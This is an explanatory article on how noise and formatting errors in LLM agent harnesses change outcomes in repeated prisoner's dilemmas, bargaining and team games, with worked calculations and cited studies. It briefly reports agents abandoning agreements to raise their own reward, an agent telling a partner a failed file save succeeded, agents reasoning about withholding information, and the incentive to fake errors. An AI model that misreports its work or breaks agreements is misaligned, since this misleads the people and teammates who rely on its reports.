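**Generous tit-for-tat** cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some fixed probability after the other player defects. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this rule in 1992.

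**Contrite tit-for-tat** tracks which players are in the wrong. A player is in the wrong after an unprovoked defection, until it next cooperates. The contrite player defects only when the other player alone is in the wrong, so it accepts one round of punishment for its own mistaken defection.

Win-stay lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund examined in 1993, repeats its last action after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0.

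The table shows what happens when two players follow the same rule and the first one defects by mistake. The generous players forgive a defection a third of the time. Two cooperating players earn 6 points between them each round, and the last column gives the total shortfall from that amount.

| Rule | Mistake | Next round | Round after that | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | B, A | A, B | B, A | 1 per round until another mistake |
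| Generous tit-for-tat | B, A | A, B (67%) or A, A (33%) | B, A (44%) or A, A (56%) | 3 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | B, A | A, B | A, A | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | B, A | B, B | A, A | 5 |

If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, a pair makes about two mistakes per hundred rounds. Generous players then average about 2.97 points a round, contrite players 2.98, and win-stay lose-shift players 2.95.

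Contrition works only if the player knows which of its actions the harness executed. Suppose the harness misreads one agent's A (cooperate) as B (defect), but that agent's prompt shows its original reply instead of the executed action. The agent will treat the other's justified retaliation as unprovoked and retaliate in turn. The other agent sees this as a new defection, and the two take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do after an error. Showing each agent its own executed actions prevents this.

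### Why tit-for-tat players end up at 2.25

When both players use tit-for-tat, player 1's move in round 1 sets what player 2 intends in round 2, player 2's move in round 2 sets what player 1 intends in round 3, and so on. Player 2's first move starts a second chain of copies in the same way. Each round contains one move from each chain, and if mistakes are independent, the chains never affect each other.

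Let *a* be the probability that an intended A becomes B, and *b* the probability that an intended B becomes A. In the long run, a chain must switch from A to B as often as it switches back. If *c* is the share of rounds in which it is at A, then

*c* × *a* = (1 − *c*) × *b*, so *c* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With symmetric noise, *a* and *b* both equal ε, so *c* is one half. Since the two chains are independent, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds, and a player's average is

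(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would earn the same. The result holds for any error rate ε strictly between 0 and 1, because a lower error rate only delays the decline. The probability that a player cooperates in round *t* is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*t*. At a 1% error rate, the players average 2.94 points over a ten-round game and 2.62 over 100 rounds, so a ten-round experiment would show little of the long-run loss.

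### How much a player can afford to forgive

A player that always forgives can be exploited. To find how forgiving a player can be without being exploited, let *g* be the probability that it cooperates after a defection, and suppose the game is long and later points count as much as earlier ones.

An opponent who defects once against a generous player gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If it cooperates in the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which costs the opponent 3 points. The single defection doesn't pay if

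2 ≤ 3(1 − *g*), so *g* ≤ 1/3

An opponent who always defects earns 5 with probability *g* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is at most 3 when *g* is at most 1/2. The first limit is stricter, so the most generous safe rule forgives one defection in three. At exactly 1/3, the opponent neither gains nor loses by defecting.

The figure depends on the payoffs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rose from 5 to 5.5, a safe player could forgive only one defection in six. The argument is also weaker when players know which round is last, because nobody can punish a defection made in that round.

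### Which rules do well in tournaments

A rule that recovers well from mistakes against a copy of itself may do badly against other rules. Against a player that always defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every other round and averages half a point per round, while tit-for-tat averages nearly one. Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift at 1% noise against the 63 strategies from Robert Axelrod's second computer tournament. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that the generous and contrite rules did well and win-stay lose-shift did poorly.

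More complicated rules can do better still. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), a strategy called DBS came first in a 176-strategy tournament with 5% noise. DBS was designed for noisy games and models how its opponent responds to the previous round. But a rule that defects forever after two defections in a row also ranked high, so forgiveness isn't always an advantage. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) pitted the original entries against a modern library of strategies. Noise lowered cooperation overall but helped some of the more elaborate original entries, the best of which came fifth of 272 strategies at 1% noise and third at 5%.

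People seem to adjust similarly. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had volunteers play repeated games in which the software sometimes reversed their intended move. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection.

Noise can also change which strategies spread through a population. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then turned them into code. Because code chose each move, there were no formatting errors during play, and the only execution noise came from the simulator, which flipped 10% of actions. Populations started with four agents of each type, and the types that scored more points tended to replace the others until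 only one type remained.

With strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the standard prompt, aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs without noise and 24% with it. Noise raised their share for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. But chance would give each type 33%, and the aggressive share with noise ranged from 14% to 40%. When two thirds of the agents started out aggressive, the aggressive share with noise was again near the starting proportion, between 52% and 77%. Noise mostly seems to have erased the cooperative strategies' advantage without giving the aggressive ones much of an advantage.

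In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculated a worse outcome for cooperation in a population of 100 players choosing among always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. At the baseline payoffs, everyone defected 28% of the time without noise, 61% at 5% noise and 80% at 10%. A defector can normally exploit a tit-for-tat player only in the first round, but when players make mistakes, the tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates by accident or copies the defector's accidental cooperation, and the defector profits again. The researchers did not include generous or contrite strategies, the two that did well for Wu and Axelrod.

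### When the default makes mistakes one-sided

The symmetric result assumes that an intended defection turns into cooperation as often as the reverse. A default action breaks this symmetry. Suppose unreadable output is the only source of error and the harness counts it as defection. Intended cooperation then becomes defection with probability ε, but intended defection never becomes cooperation.

For two tit-for-tat players, mutual defection is now absorbing, meaning that they can never leave it. Each copies the other's B, and no mistake can produce an A. The path there has two stages:

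1. Either player can make the first mistake, which takes about 1/(2ε) rounds, or 50 rounds at ε = 1%. The players then alternate between A, B and B, A.
2. In each round of this alternation, only one player intends A. It takes another 1/ε rounds on average, or 100, for a mistake to turn that A into B.

The exact average number of rounds to mutual defection is (3 − 2ε) / (ε(2 − ε)), or just under 150 when ε is 1%. The probability of having reached mutual defection by round *n* is (1 − (1 − ε)^*n*)². At the same ε, this is 0.9% after ten rounds and 40% after 100, so a short experiment would almost never show this outcome.

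If the harness counts unreadable output as cooperation instead, two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating never stop. If one of them defects once on purpose, they take turns defecting until an unreadable reply replaces an intended retaliation and restores mutual cooperation. This takes about 100 rounds if 1% of replies are unreadable.

Real harnesses can make both kinds of mistake, because a parser may misread an action in either direction. The formula for *c* covers this case. In the example conversion matrices, 4% of outputs were unreadable and the parser misread 1% of the rest. At these rates, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in 16% of rounds in the long run and average 1.46 points if the default is B. If the default is A, the same model behaviour leads to cooperation in 84% of rounds and an average of 2.81 points.

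Mistakes reduce cooperation much less when both players are generous. If 1% of outputs are unreadable and each is treated as defection, generous players still cooperate in about 97% of rounds, because either player may forgive a defection at any point. Two players using win-stay lose-shift also recover, since both return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection.

Treating an unreadable reply as a defection is not unusual. In the ten-round games of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the harness did this if a reply was still unreadable after one retry. The paper calls this choice conservative because it avoids dropping failed games. One of the study's fixed opponents played tit-for-tat, so it would have retaliated against a defection recorded because of a formatting error.

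Han and colleagues substituted defection for a model's action after three failed attempts. They argue that this can only lower the measured cooperation rate, which is true of the substituted action itself. The effect on later rounds is less certain. One of their five models, Qwen3 235B, was slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, so a substituted defection by its partner could have made it more likely to cooperate in the next round.

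### How language models respond to a defection

These calculations apply to players that follow fixed rules, but language models don't follow any of these rules exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes GPT-4 as particularly unforgiving. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even when the partner went back to cooperating. If two players behave like this, the first mistake ends cooperation permanently. At 1% noise, that happens in about 18% of ten-round games (1 − 0.99²⁰).

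Other models were more tolerant. The survey also reports that Fontana and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that defected at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected only occasionally. Such tolerance would limit the damage from mistakes, but it also makes the models easier to exploit. All these models are old, and neither result shows how current models respond.

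*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a test using a game in which two firms choose how much to produce. Each firm earns most from steady cooperation at 3.75 units, but has an incentive to produce more. In round 6 the researchers raised one firm's output to 5.625, and the agent running the other firm retaliated by producing 5. In round 7 they cut the first firm's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. The agent resumed cooperation only after a conciliatory move, which the researchers had also made on the first firm's behalf. An agent that defects because of a formatting error may not know it has defected, and so may not make such a move.

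An accidental defection could also change the behaviour of the agent that made it. In all five models that Han and colleagues tested, an agent's own previous move predicted its next one better than its partner's previous move did, although the difference was small for Claude Haiku 4.5. If models continue whatever pattern their history shows, a defection that the harness entered by mistake might lead the same agent to defect again. But this is only a correlation, and an agent with a fixed strategy of defecting would also repeat its moves. Inserting a false move into an agent's history at random would distinguish the two explanations.

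### How noisy is model play?

Han and colleagues estimated ε from how closely each model followed a known rule. The models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, and each made 40,000 decisions across different payoffs, languages and personas. The researchers compared each player's moves with four rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift) and chose the best fit. The implied ε is the number of rounds in which the player broke that rule, divided by ten.

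| Model | Rounds out of ten that broke the nearest rule | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.12 | 0.212 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.07 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.74 | 0.074 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.73 | 0.073 |

These values of ε are not rates of formatting error. The evidence is clearest for Gemini, whose log records every attempt. None of its 40,000 replies needed a retry or a default, yet its implied ε is about 11%. The harness could have misread some replies without recording an error, but misreading 11% of one-word choices would be surprising. For the other four models, the only available limit on formatting errors comes from a check that flagged any run in which more than 2% of decisions fell back on the default. Even a 2% rate would be small compared with the implied 21% for GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

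A model can depart from all four rules without making a mistake. The prompt announced that the game would last ten rounds, so a player might sensibly cooperate nine times and defect in the last round. If its partner cooperated throughout, that player would break the nearest rule once and get an implied ε of 0.1. A player that followed generous tit-for-tat perfectly would also appear to make a mistake whenever it forgave a defection. Han and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figures, and mention end-game reasoning and sensitivity to the prompt as other causes.

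Choosing the best-fitting rule afterwards has the opposite effect, because it makes play look less random than it was. A player who tossed a coin every round would, on average, deviate from the closer of always cooperate and always defect in only 3.8 rounds of a ten-round game, and adding two more rules can only lower that number. Completely random play would therefore give an ε below 0.38 instead of 0.5. The implied rates are best read as a measure of how poorly four simple rules describe each model.

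In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated artificial games from the same four rules, flipped 5% of the moves, and trained software to recognise which rule had produced each game. A neural network that reads moves in sequence still identified about 94% of the noisy games correctly, while two simpler methods lost accuracy. The researchers chose the 5% rate, so the test measures how well the software tolerates mistakes, not how often language models make them.

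The analysis of real models included only games that the software could assign to one rule with more than 90% confidence. This filter probably removed many of the games with the most irregular play, whatever the cause.

### Where formatting errors break the theory

The calculations above assume that each mistake occurs independently with a fixed probability. Alanqary and colleagues' model of human judgement makes the same assumption about slips. Formatting errors can violate this assumption in several ways.

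Mistaken actions tend to repeat. An average error rate of 1% could mean that every agent makes an error once in a hundred rounds, or that one agent in a hundred never produces a readable action. If unreadable actions default to defection, the second kind of agent defects in every round without ever choosing to. A generous partner that forgives a third of the time earns 0.67 points a round against it, compared with 1 point for a partner that always retaliates. Gumaan found that small models can also become more likely to write a failed move once it is in the prompt. The first error may therefore raise the chance of a second.

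Repeated errors are also harder to recognise as accidents, because observers take a quick correction as a sign of a slip. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. Turning back after one step looks like a slip, but walking all the way to the bus stop looks like a bad plan. Similarly, one defection followed by cooperation can pass for an accident, whereas four in a row look deliberate even if a broken schema caused them all.

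Two agents may also fail at the same time. Many studies pair a model with a copy of itself and give both nearly the same prompt, so a confusing instruction or an overly long history could affect both at once. In the extreme case where symmetric mistakes always occur in both players together, two tit-for-tat players would switch back and forth between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They would average (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points, which is worse than the 2.25 they get from independent mistakes. Win-stay lose-shift would handle this case well because it returns to cooperation immediately after both players defect.

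The error rate may also change during a game. In the games of Lorè and colleagues, the final round had more unreadable actions than it would have had if they were spread evenly across rounds. Late errors do less damage because few rounds remain for retaliation. Errors could also become more likely after a surprise. A model that sees an unexpected defection may reason for longer and hit its token limit, and a harness that defaults to defection would then record a second defection. Researchers could test this by comparing the rate of unreadable replies after cooperation with the rate after defection.

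How much an agent should forgive depends on how common accidents are, which agents in these experiments usually don't know. A prompt could state the fallback rule and the expected error rate, or the harness could mark substituted actions in the history that both players see. Marking them gives a cooperative partner a reason not to retaliate, but it also gives an agent playing against an opponent an incentive to fake errors.

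## How do these errors change the outcome of a negotiation?

A negotiation produces at most one deal, so a single unreadable reply can make both sides lose everything they stood to gain. A valid offer with the wrong terms can be worse for the agent that wrote it, because the other side may accept it. Agents also sometimes agree on a plan in conversation and then submit a different one, though the evidence doesn't show that formatting errors are the cause.

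### When a failed reply counts as walking away

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* reports experiments by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan on how language models divide items that each side values differently. Two agents take turns making offers, and either can walk away and take its outside option. Payoffs are discounted, so a deal is worth less the later it comes. The researchers compared nine language model variants, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with hand-written strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested seven levels of prompting.

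Under the prompt's rules, any invalid counteroffer or response outside the exact format counts as walking away. Walking away from a good offer is also one of the five agent mistakes that the study lists. Suppose an agent with an outside option of 20 receives an offer worth 45. It decides to accept but adds a friendly sentence that the format doesn't allow. The harness ends the talks, the agent gets 20, and the log records that it walked away from a good offer.

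An invalid counteroffer has the same effect. If an agent's counteroffer includes three hats when the pool has only two, the harness records an exit, even though a counteroffer is meant to continue the negotiation.

Treating unreadable or invalid replies as walking away can inflate the count of mistakes. For example, an agent might hold an offer better than its outside option on 1,000 turns, explicitly walk away on 20 of them, and write something unreadable or invalid on another 30. The recorded mistake rate would be 5%, although the agent chose to leave on only 2% of turns. The rule can also hide errors. When the standing offer is worse than the outside option, leaving is the right decision, so an unreadable reply is recorded as a correct decision.

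According to a 2025 workshop abstract of the study, added strategic guidance reduced blatant mistakes, but this did not hold generally in the later full paper. The abstract doesn't separate failed output from chosen exits, so even a clear trend could reflect better formatting instead of better bargaining. The harness could separate the two by recording whether each exit was explicit.

The main results depend on the same rule. The researchers treated the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, estimated the payoffs when agents met, and used those payoffs to find an equilibrium in which nobody would gain by switching to another agent. Any accidental exit would have changed the payoffs used in this calculation, both for the agent that failed and for its partner. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and gave the best balance between total value and fairness, but these models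 date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

### What an accidental breakdown costs

Suppose two agents would reach a deal on the sixth turn, but each turn has a 2% chance of a failed reply that ends the talks. The chance that the talks break down by accident is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. The table shows the resulting loss if the deal is worth 50 points to each side and the buyer has the weaker outside option.

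| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal | 50 | 50 |
| Outside option | 10 | 30 |
| Loss if the talks break down | 40 | 20 |
| Average loss at an 11.4% risk | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The buyer loses twice as much as the seller, whichever of them makes the errors. If only the seller's model can fail, on any of its three turns, the chance of a breakdown falls to 5.9%, but the buyer still loses more, an average of 2.4 points compared with the seller's 1.2.

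Most of this loss comes from the fallback rule. If a failed reply only wasted a turn, and each wasted turn cut the deal's value by 5%, each side would lose about 0.3 points on average.

The risk also makes haggling less worthwhile. If the buyer already has an offer worth 50, a counteroffer adds at least one more turn on which the talks could collapse. Even if the seller is certain to accept the new terms, those terms must raise the buyer's payoff by about 0.8 points to offset the added risk (0.02 × 40 / 0.98).

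If both sides know that a formatting error could occur, that risk can change the terms of their deal even when no error occurs. In a 1986 paper on bargaining, Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky compared two reasons for settling quickly. The first is that delay makes a deal less valuable. In that case, an outside option matters only if it is better than what its holder would get by bargaining, so two equally patient sides with outside options of 10 and 30 points would still split 100 points about evenly.

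In the second case, the talks may collapse by accident. Each side then gets roughly its outside option plus half of what remains after both outside options are subtracted. Here 60 points remain, so the buyer gets about 40 and the seller about 60. A known formatting risk therefore favours the side with the better outside option. This result assumes that both sides calculate their best strategy, which language model agents may not do.

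### Failed replies in a freight market

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, used a similar fallback rule in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers negotiated prices in several separate talks at once, and a matching procedure then paired those that had reached deals. An offer outside the permitted range ended those talks exactly as an explicit rejection would. The nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, had two retries before a forfeit and a 90-second limit on each call. Their first attempts were valid between 25% and 98% of the time.

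In one of the logged forfeits, DeepSeek-R1 7B, acting as a shipper, wrote the action "accept" with a price of 3,022.19, but the schema allowed a price only with an offer. The model gave the same answer three times, used up its retries and lost the negotiation.

A human reader would probably take that answer as an acceptance, but it may have been a misformatted offer of 3,022.19. There may also have been no offer the model could accept. Two turns earlier, it had written "accept" in the correct format, and the harness had rejected the action because no offer on the table met the model's limit. The log didn't keep the other side's offers, so it's impossible to tell whether the agent lost a deal because of the formatting error.

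Retries and alternative partners prevented many failures from becoming lost deals. As a carrier, Qwen2.5 7B got the format right on only 55% of first attempts, yet it found a match on every simulated day. It was negotiating with four shippers at once, so if talks with one failed, it could still reach a deal with another, which is impossible for two agents that can deal only with each other.

Because of the scoring, the same kind of failure looked harmless for a carrier but serious for a shipper. A carrier's score was the agreed price minus the route's average reference price, or zero without a match. One simple rule-based carrier averaged −61 dollars because it often agreed to low prices. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a match on only 3% of days and averaged −0.4 dollars, which was significantly better in statistical terms. As a shipper, the same model averaged a profit of 4 dollars, compared with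 1,163 dollars for the rule-based agent.

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues point out that the carrier result mostly reflects the zeros. They trace this model's failures to the 90-second limit, which nearly all its calls reached on the single workstation they used. A late reply is a missing action, but it doesn't show that the model had decided what to do.

### Deals that the parser records as breakdowns

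Formatting errors can also make the data show a breakdown that didn't happen. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an audit of 30 negotiations in which agents running Llama 3.1 8B discussed in ordinary prose how to divide two goods. The parser recorded a deal only if an agent wrote the word ACCEPT on a line of its own. It recorded 27 deals and three failures, which the researchers then read in full.

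In one of the three recorded breakdowns, the agents had settled on an allocation without using the required word. In another, the agent had written ACCEPT on the same line as the terms. The third combined real confusion with a format mismatch. The paper concludes that two of the three were really agreements, so the success rate was about 97%, not 90%. The researchers read only the failures, so they couldn't find any mistakes among the 27 recorded deals.

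Asking both sides what they agreed can reveal that they understood a recorded deal differently. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) used this check when GPT-4 Turbo agents divided 100 dollars. After an acceptance, each agent stated how much it and its opponent had kept. If the answers differed, both agents received a payoff of −1 and the game was excluded. When the agents bargained over several goods, only the agent that had made the final offer restated it, so there was no second answer to compare.

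### A valid offer with the two sides reversed

In the Michigan format, an agent lists the items it gives to the other side. In a negotiation game from the AI company Softmax, each offer instead lists the items the proposer takes. An agent that follows the wrong convention writes a valid offer for the reverse of the division it wants.

Suppose the pool contains four books and two hats, and the proposer values a book at 5 points and a hat at 20. It decides to keep both hats and one book, worth 45 points, and to give away three books. But it writes the bundle it wants to keep in the field for the bundle it gives:

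`{"give": {"books": 1, "hats": 2}}`

The harness accepts this because the pool contains those items. No check on quantities could catch the error, because if one bundle fits within the pool, so does the remainder. The damage depends on the other agent's tastes. In the table, an agent with similar tastes has the same values as the proposer, and an agent with opposite tastes values a book at 15 and a hat at 0.

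| Other agent's tastes | Intended offer: proposer, other | Executed offer: proposer, other |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 45, 15 | 15, 45 |
| Opposite | 45, 45 | 15, 15 |

Suppose each agent also has an outside option worth 20. If the agents have similar tastes, the other agent would have rejected the intended offer but accepts the reversed one, which leaves the proposer with less than the 20 it would have got by walking away. If they have opposite tastes, the intended offer would have been excellent for both, but the reversed offer is worth only 15 to the other agent, which rejects it. The error then wastes a turn and misleads the other agent about what the proposer wants.

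In general, if the whole pool is worth *V* to the proposer and it wants to keep a bundle worth *v*, acceptance of the reversed offer gives it *V* − *v*. Its loss compared with the intended division is

*v* − (*V* − *v*) = 2*v* − *V*

In the example this is 2 × 45 − 60, or 30 points. The more an agent wants, the more it gives away by mistake, but an agent that wants exactly half the value loses nothing.

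If the format asked for both bundles, the harness could catch some of these errors by checking that the bundles add up to the pool. That check would miss an agent that swapped both labels. Softmax also lets agents attach a short message to an offer. A message such as "I'd like to keep the hats" could reveal the mistake to the other side, but the mistaken offer would still stand because only the structured offer is binding.

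Agents do make losing offers in real games, although the cause is usually unclear. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents traded coloured chips by filling in separate fields for what the proposer would get and give. The prompt told agents never to propose a trade that lost them money. Yet in the game with two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to have lost about 0.31 dollars on average for each of its proposals that was accepted. Swapping the two fields would turn a profitable trade into a losing one that other players would want to accept. Poor arithmetic could also produce losing offers, and the published averages are not enough to tell the two apart.

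Some bargaining rules also stop an agent from correcting a mistaken offer. In the freight market, a shipper could never offer less than it had offered before. If it meant to write 2,400 dollars but wrote 2,900, and both were within its permitted range, a later offer of 2,400 would be an illegal move, and the shipper could offer no less than 2,900 for the rest of the negotiation.

### Impossible offers and how the other side responds

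An impossible offer can be a deliberate choice not to trade rather than an error. In their chip-trading study, Qian and colleagues told agents in the prompt that they could pass by requesting more chips than anyone could give. But an offer to give away more chips than the agent holds breaks the rules, so a count of impossible trades would need to separate the two. Qian and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. They reported that these models "could not reliably propose valid trades" but did not give an error rate.

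*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 13 language model agents negotiate a price against a simulator with known rules. It logs three kinds of serious violation: invalid actions, prices outside the public limits, and prices worse than the agent's reservation price (the worst price it may accept). The headline figure combines all three, but only invalid actions are likely to be mainly formatting errors, since a readable price beyond the agent's own limit may be a bad decision.

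The benchmark also includes negotiations where no acceptable deal exists. An agent that ends one of these by accident would still get the right outcome, so its deal rate alone would not reveal the error. Where a deal was possible, the frontier models nearly always reached one, so accidental breakdowns must have been rare for those models in this setup. Mistaken prices could still have reduced the value of their deals.

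If the harness passes on an invalid offer instead of ending the talks, the other agent has to respond to it. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) describes a game in which GPT-4 offered a fair split and GPT-3.5 answered with an impossible exchange of money. GPT-4 recognised that the move was illegal but still changed its own offer for the worse. This is one anecdote about old models, but it shows that an error can affect the terms even when the other side knows something has gone wrong, much as a mistaken defection can affect later rounds of a repeated game.

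### Agreements that don't reach the submitted action

In the bargaining games above, accepting an offer fixes the terms. Many real agreements instead leave each side to carry out its own part. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested whether language model agents do this reliably.

Two agents shared a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, and each had private projects that needed particular combinations of them. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages and reason in a private scratchpad. The agents then submitted their purchases separately as JSON. If their combined purchases of any resource exceeded the supply, the round was overdrawn and both agents scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games against copies of themselves and against each other.

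Overall, 15.7% of rounds were overdrawn. The rate was 24.7% when the agents' goals conflicted most and 6.9% when they were fully compatible. When copies of the same model played the games with the most conflict, conversation reduced the share of overdrawn rounds from about 78% to about 31%.

A language model judge read the transcripts and labelled rounds where an agent abandoned an agreement. It labelled 41.7% of overdrawn rounds and 17.1% of all rounds, which implies that it labelled about 12.5% of the rounds that weren't overdrawn. More than 60% of the abandoned agreements therefore didn't lead to an overdraw, presumably because enough of each resource was left over. These figures are approximate, since the judge agreed only moderately with human readers on a sample of 40 rounds.

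Suppose the supply is 10 units of stone and the agents agree to take 6 and 4. The first agent then submits 8, and the round is overdrawn. Its partner sees only the purchase, but the first agent's private reasoning could be used to tell which of three explanations is correct.

| Explanation | Private reasoning before the purchase | Submitted amount |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten commitment | Works out a new plan that needs 8 and doesn't mention the agreement | 8 |
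| Strategic reversal | Recalls the agreement but chooses 8 for a higher reward | 8 |
| Action-formatting error | Settles on the agreed 6 | 8 |

Yao and colleagues read transcripts by hand and found two recurring patterns. In "proposer amnesia", the agent that had suggested a split worked out a new one without referring to its own proposal. This matches the first row. In "self-commitment abandonment", the other side accepted an agent's plan, but the agent then switched to an allocation that maximised its own reward. The switch could be strategic, or the agent may have noticed a better option and forgotten what it had promised.

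Neither pattern is evidence of a formatting error, because in both the agent chose a different allocation before it wrote the JSON, and the submission could have matched that choice. Cases like the third row can't be identified from the judge's label, because the judge compares the purchase with the conversation, not with the final plan in the private scratchpad.

The higher overdraw rate under conflict also suggests that writing errors weren't the main cause. The agents filled in the same kind of JSON whether or not their goals conflicted, so they should have miswritten quantities about equally often. This argument isn't conclusive, because a wrong quantity is more likely to exceed the supply when both agents want the same resource.

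A deliberate reversal is often a poor strategy in this game. If the agreement uses up the whole supply of stone, an agent that takes more than its share gets zero unless its partner happens to take less. An agent may still reverse deliberately, and Yao and colleagues leave the task of separating failures of communication from rational defection to future work.

Another experiment tested whether agents abandoned agreements because they didn't understand each other's needs. In 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, both agents could see all the projects from the start. Overdrawn rounds fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%, a difference of about five rounds out of 480 that could easily be chance.

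This result makes misunderstanding a less likely cause, but it doesn't distinguish among the three explanations in the table, because seeing a partner's projects wouldn't remind an agent of a promise it had forgotten, remove the temptation to break one, or correct a miswritten number.

The damage from an overdraw was usually temporary. The next round produced a positive score 83.3% of the time, and the agents almost never repeated the failed allocation. Agents negotiating a single deal would have no later round in which to recover.

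To help separate these explanations, the harness could fill in the JSON with the agreed quantities and ask each agent to confirm or edit them. This would remind each agent of what it promised and remove the need to copy the numbers. If an agent then changed 6 to 8, it would be much less plausible that it had forgotten the agreement or miswritten the number.

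## How does one agent's bad action affect a team?

When agents share a goal, one lost or wrong action can delay several teammates or give them false information. The damage depends more on whether anyone notices an error before other agents rely on it than on how often errors occur. Agents also withhold information, break commitments and fail to settle on an action, and a teammate often can't tell these failures from a formatting error.

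### How an error spreads

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a team game in which errors could spread in several ways. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Agents ask each other for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps its copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

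On each turn, an agent writes one JSON object that lists all its actions. If a harness discarded the object because of a missing brace, every teammate expecting a piece from that agent would have to wait another round.

A wrong value can do more harm than a missing one because the recipient uses it. Suppose an agent means to send a budget figure of 65 but writes 56. Agents in this game are allowed to alter the values they send, so the harness accepts the number. The recipient's task then earns half as much, while the sender loses nothing. Teammates could easily mistake the error for sabotage.

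An agent can also report a failed action as done. For example, it tries to save a file, the harness rejects the command, and the agent tells its partner the file is ready. The partner writes code that depends on the file, and a third agent builds on that code. When a test fails, the error appears in the work of an agent that didn't cause it.

### Why catching errors matters more than counting them

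Suppose five agents take 20 actions each, and every action has an independent 1% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This isn't the chance that the team fails, because the team may repair the error in time. Let *c* be the share of errors that it catches and repairs before anyone relies on them. The chance that at least one error gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *c*))¹⁰⁰

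| Share of errors caught | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

A team that makes errors in 5% of its actions but catches 99% of those errors lets through errors in only 0.05% of its actions. It is much safer than a team with a 1% error rate and no checks.

The type of error affects *c*, because the harness can catch rejected actions but not misread ones. Strict parsing can therefore help a team even if it increases the number of recorded errors.

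A team that checks its work more often has less to redo after an error. If an error is equally likely at any of 100 actions and every later action builds on it, a team that checks only at the end must redo an average of about 50 later actions. Checking after every ten actions reduces that average to between four and five.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that capable agents can correct early mistakes, so the first error in a failed run may not be the one that caused the failure. To build a test set with known causes of failure, they took successful runs and inserted errors that made the task fail.

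### Withholding information or failing to send it

Yadav and colleagues wanted to know whether agents in their game failed because they wouldn't help or because they couldn't play well. They compared eight models with a simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task. The program completed about 204 tasks per game.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. A low score pointed to agents that didn't reply when software sent the requests, and to agents that asked for too little or submitted tasks badly when software answered them. They also searched the private thoughts that each agent had to write alongside its actions for language about withholding or bargaining. In a separate test, they paid agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared.

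The first three columns of figures give completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Thoughts about withholding or bargaining | Change in tasks with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% | +191% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% | +75% |
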